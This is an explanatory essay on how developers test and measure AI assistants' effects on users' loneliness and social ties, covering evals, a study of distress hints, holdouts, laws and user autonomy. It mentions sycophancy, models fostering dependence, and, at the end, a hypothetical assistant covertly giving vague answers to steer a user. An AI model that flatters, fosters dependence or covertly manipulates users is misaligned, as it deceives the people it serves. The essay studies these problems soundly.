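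Suppose 1,000 people ask how firmly to word a reminder to a client, and the assistant adds that a colleague who knows the client might have advice. Perhaps 300 of them have such a colleague, and 60 go and ask, for three minutes each. That makes 180 minutes of conversation. The other 700 each spend three seconds reading a sentence that doesn't apply to them, which adds up to 35 minutes. The suggestion looks worthwhile on these numbers, although the assistant can't tell which of the 1,000 people it is talking to.

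This exercise involves imagining many people sending one message, but the bookkeeper sends forty in a month. A suggestion that helps her once could annoy her by the tenth time. But losing forty small contacts might matter, even though losing one hardly does. To choose a good policy for her, a company would have to imagine everyone who asks such questions month after month, and their colleagues.

An assistant can't work out those effects from a single conversation, but a company might be able to. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and that it can use what it learns to write more specific guidelines. If a long trial found that some kind of reply led people to spend less time with others, a guideline could tell the model to avoid it.

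### When following a rule is enough

A police officer enforcing a speed limit can't tell whether a particular fast car will crash, but only has to check its speed, because researchers know that speed makes crashes more likely. A rule about mentioning a user's friends needs similar evidence that the assistant follows it, that users act on what the assistant writes, and that this does them some good.

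Suppose an assistant follows the rule in 870 of 1,000 relevant conversations. If a tenth of the users in those conversations contact someone as a result, and half of these contacts leave the user feeling more connected, about 43 people benefit. If only one user in a hundred contacts someone, about four benefit, even though the assistant follows the rule just as often.

OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested them on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and two later models in 84% and 87%.

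The test has fewer than three conversations per part, so it can't show much about any single rule, including the one on real-world ties. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important or common each situation is. They also used simple everyday requests and graded only the replies, so the test didn't measure whether a user then phoned a friend.

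There is little evidence on that second step. In the experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues, people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it, but they already had a conversation in mind. Most participants in the British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o said they had followed the advice, but were no better off weeks later. An assistant can therefore influence what people do, but a company shouldn't assume that this improves their social lives.

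### Testing for dependence over many messages

A test with a single message can't show how an assistant behaves as a user grows attached to it, so developers also use multi-turn tests, which cover a longer exchange. The user's messages in these tests either follow a fixed script or come from a second language model that plays the user and responds to what the assistant writes.

A developer might test for dependence by having a language model play a student who has just moved to a new city and has one close friend at home. Over twenty sessions, the student first asks about coursework, then mentions cancelling a weekend with the friend, and later writes that only the assistant understands her. A grader reads the transcripts and counts the replies in which the assistant claims to need her, accepts being her only confidant, or asks about the friend.

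A script gives every assistant the same messages, so any difference in the replies comes from the assistants. But if an assistant asks a scripted student how she is coping, her next message will still be about her coursework. A simulated student can answer the question, though her conversation with each assistant will be different.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It uses the term for signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update concerning mental and emotional distress in general, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%.

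A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 65 to 80% reduction could mean that unsatisfactory replies fell from 50% to between 10 and 17.5%, or from 5% to between 1 and 1.75%. The kind of conversation tested also matters, as a recent study shows.

### Distress revealed at once or gradually

In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues tested whether assistants respond differently when people reveal distress gradually. Three community mental health support workers in London helped them design nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. In each, a user sends 21 messages about everyday matters, such as replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg, and also gives five hints. In the depression scenarios, the hints are about poor sleep, appetite, motivation and concentration, and withdrawing from other people.

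The researchers either put all five hints in the last message or spread them evenly over the conversation. Two of the support workers decided what kind of reply each scenario called for, on a five-step scale from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower standard in the other three. An AI judge then graded each assistant's reply to the last message.

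| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested any support, hints together | Suggested any support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

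Only one of the support workers expected a weaker response when the hints were spread out, and only for one scenario. Yet four of the six models almost never met the standard when the hints were spread out. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only with the hints together would have seen a mediocre result and missed the much worse result with the hints spread out.

The last two columns make the failure look less complete, because GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support even when the hints were spread out. But the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. The researchers graded only the reply to the last message, so an assistant that had already urged the user to see a doctor could have scored badly for not repeating the advice.

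The judge was a Claude model, and the two Claude models did best, which is a reason for some caution. One of the researchers graded 80 replies by hand, and those grades closely matched the judge's, so bias towards Claude models is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety filters that companies add to their products, so the products could do better or worse.

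Peart and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences. A company can easily specify, test and defend a reply to an explicit statement about suicide, but a rule for five passing remarks is much harder to write. The companies' rules also differ. Anthropic wants Claude to share information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for. The researchers can't show that these rules caused the differences, and they suggest running the same model with two different sets of instructions to test this.

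Someone who is slowly replacing friends with an assistant might mention a cancelled dinner in March and an unanswered message in May, usually while asking about something else. These signs are more ordinary and further apart than any in the study, so an assistant that misses five hints in 21 messages is very unlikely to detect them.

### Why a simulated user can't lose a friend

A developer could simulate a year of conversations, with the signs spread out realistically. Mitchell and colleagues list such simulations among the main ways to study long-term effects, alongside controlled trials and studies of people using a product in ordinary life. Simulations are quick and put nobody at risk.

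But if the simulated student cancels a weekend with a friend and the friend stops inviting her, that happens because the developer or the language model wrote the story that way. In another simulation, the friend might turn up at her door. The result reflects assumptions about how friendships work, and researchers mainly want to find out whether those assumptions are right.

Tests with simulated users can show that an assistant discourages people from seeing their friends, which is a good reason not to release it. But they can't show whether real people will see their friends less once they use the assistant, just as crash-test dummies can't show whether people drive faster because their car feels safe. Even if the assistant behaves well in these tests, its developer still has to ask real people whether they see their friends as often as before.

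### What companies count after release

Once an assistant is in use, its developer can look for signs of trouble in real conversations. Peart and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every billion weekly users, that is 1.5 million and 700,000 people, respectively.

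A weekly figure can't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same users made up the 0.15% every week, the annual share would also be 0.15%, which would suggest a small group in lasting trouble. If different users appeared each week, the annual share would be 7.8%, which would suggest a much larger group who each had one bad week. A company would have to follow the same users over time to tell these cases apart.

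Rare problems are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are overly attached to an assistant. Software that reads their messages recognizes 135 of them, but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, which is 499 people. The company would report a rate of 0.63% instead of the true 0.15%, and almost four in five of the users it had flagged would not be overly attached.

Emotional reliance is even harder to detect, because OpenAI's definition depends partly on what the attachment could replace. A user's messages may show that she is fond of ChatGPT, but they seldom show that she used to spend that time on the phone with her sister.

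Anthropic's broader study of personal conversations, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), defines measures of users' mood, referrals and pushback, among others. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that people who talked to Claude about emotional matters tended to become more positive as the conversation went on.

This is a good sign, but it still measures only what happens within a conversation. The bookkeeper would also have sounded more cheerful after an assistant told her she had done nothing wrong by missing her sister's lunch. Supportive and flattering replies can both improve someone's mood within ten minutes, so Anthropic would have to ask its users again later to find out which kind they had received. Its published evaluations of how Claude protects users' well-being focus on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, all of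 which a grader can look for in a transcript.

### Keeping some users on the old version

OpenAI has committed to optimizing its models' replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To tell whether time spent on ChatGPT is beneficial, it would need to know how its users are doing outside ChatGPT. It could find out with a randomized holdout, in which a random group of users keeps the old version of a product while everyone else gets the new one.

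The company would first ask volunteers how lonely they feel and how many people they see, then assign them to the two versions by chance. It would repeat the questions after one, three and six months. The estimated effect of the new version is again a difference in differences,

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{\text{new, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{new, before}})-(\bar Y_{\text{old, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{old, before}})$$

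where each $\bar Y$ is a group's average score. Suppose loneliness on the scale from 1 to 4 rises from 2.22 to 2.24 with the new version and falls from 2.22 to 2.20 with the old one. The effect is then 0.04 points, or about d = 0.05.

Companies already assign users to versions at random in A/B tests, so a holdout adds the surveys and the months of waiting. It also has an advantage over most of the trials described so far, because people use the assistant whenever they like for their own purposes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that trial participants have to talk to a chatbot on a schedule and may behave differently because they know that researchers are recording them. In a holdout, the company still hears only from users willing to answer questions about their friends.

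The main practical difficulty is that old versions don't last. In 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January and its style in February. It launched GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, revised it on 16 March, and was revising GPT-5.5 Instant by the end of May. A six-month holdout that began in January would have compared the January version with several successors. It could have shown whether all the changes together left people lonelier, but not which change was responsible.

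Some users would also go without improvements for half a year. That delay is easy to justify for a friendlier tone, but not for a fix that helps the assistant respond to someone in danger. A company would have to give urgent fixes to both groups, and it should let anyone in the holdout leave. People who dislike the old version might use a competitor's assistant, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

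Like other comparisons between versions, a holdout can't show how people would fare without an assistant. It also misses most effects on users' colleagues and friends, unless the company assigns whole offices or towns to each version.

To let outsiders check the result, the company should preregister the study's outcomes and length. Afterward, it should report how many people it invited to each group, how many answered each survey, and how the two versions differed. Independent researchers would also need the individual survey answers, with names removed. They could check the main result without reading any conversations, which would protect users' privacy.

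They would also need to know about every holdout the company ran. If it ran ten in which the new version made no real difference, there would still be about a 22% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant benefit. A company that published only that one would mislead people even if all the numbers it reported were correct.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 requires developers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must direct users to crisis services. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires developers to make reasonable efforts to notice and respond when users mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to tell them about crisis services. Peart and colleagues criticize both laws for leaving out distress that people reveal gradually or indirectly. Neither law requires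 a company to find out whether its users become lonelier or see less of other people.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act applies to generative AI services, but its definitions have so far left out general-purpose assistants. Even if Parliament extends the Act to them, the relevant duties would concern content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm.

It makes sense to begin with suicide prevention because the harm is grave and a regulator can check whether a company has a protocol and whether its chatbot gives out a crisis number. Holding a company responsible for a user's loneliness would be much harder, since the cause may be unrelated to the chatbot, such as a friend moving away.

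Lawsuits have the same limit. Several families sued Google and Character.AI over teenagers' suicides, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. Each of those cases concerned a particular child. If an assistant makes 100 million people 0.02 standard deviations lonelier, none of them can show that it affected them personally. Someone who never agreed to any company's terms, but is affected by a coworker's use of an assistant, would have an even weaker case.

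A law could avoid this problem by requiring large companies to measure social effects and publish the results, much like a duty to report pollution, without setting a limit on loneliness. The law would work only if the measurements were good, so lawmakers would need to require something like a holdout to prevent companies from complying by surveying only their happiest users.

### Should companies steer adults' social lives?

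Some users already object to the existing rules. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. They complained that they didn't feel the same connection with its successor, GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discourage the kind of bond they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

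These users are adults, and how much time they want to spend with other people is their own business. Publishers don't put reminders to see friends in long novels. A company also knows little about the lives it would be trying to influence. Advice to reconnect with family, for example, is good for many people but bad for someone whose family mistreats her.

OpenAI seems to share some of this concern. The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, and promoting human relationships could look like such an agenda. OpenAI could answer that promoting them serves the user, but people who interfere in someone's life for that person's good usually believe they are helping too.

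One response is to let users choose how their assistant behaves. ChatGPT's settings include a choice of tone and warmth, and Claude's users can turn off suggestions to seek professional help. This protects people who know what they want. But people tend to choose by how replies feel, and in the experiment with three chatbots, more than half preferred the sycophantic one. The bookkeeper has no reason to open the settings because nothing seems wrong.

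Companies could also tell users what their tests show. If a company found through a holdout that people met slightly fewer friends after six months with a new version, it could tell users and leave the decision to them. This respects users' freedom better than a hidden adjustment, though it may not change much. In the study of warning labels, people who had read about the harms of sycophancy were influenced by it just as much as people who hadn't.

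A third response is that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, says that a model's behaviour comes from explicit design decisions and how they generalize, in both intended and unintended ways. Every version of a model involves such decisions. When someone writes "I'm feeling a little lonely tonight", the assistant has to answer somehow.

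In the Model Spec's sample reply to that message, for example, the assistant offers to talk about what is on the user's mind or to chat about something else, but doesn't ask whether there is anyone the user would like to call. The reply is kind and follows the rule, but it also invites the user to spend the evening with ChatGPT. If a million people send that message, a different reply would probably lead some of them to spend the evening differently.

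This argument shows that companies are responsible for their defaults, but it doesn't entitle them to pursue whatever social life they consider best. When the bookkeeper asks about the hotel breakfast, an assistant could answer and suggest checking the firm's own rule with a colleague, or it could give a deliberately vague answer so that she has to ask someone. Both might lead to a conversation with the woman at the next desk. A company could tell users about the first approach, and most would welcome it. It would have to hide the second, because the bookkeeper would switch assistants as soon as she found out.
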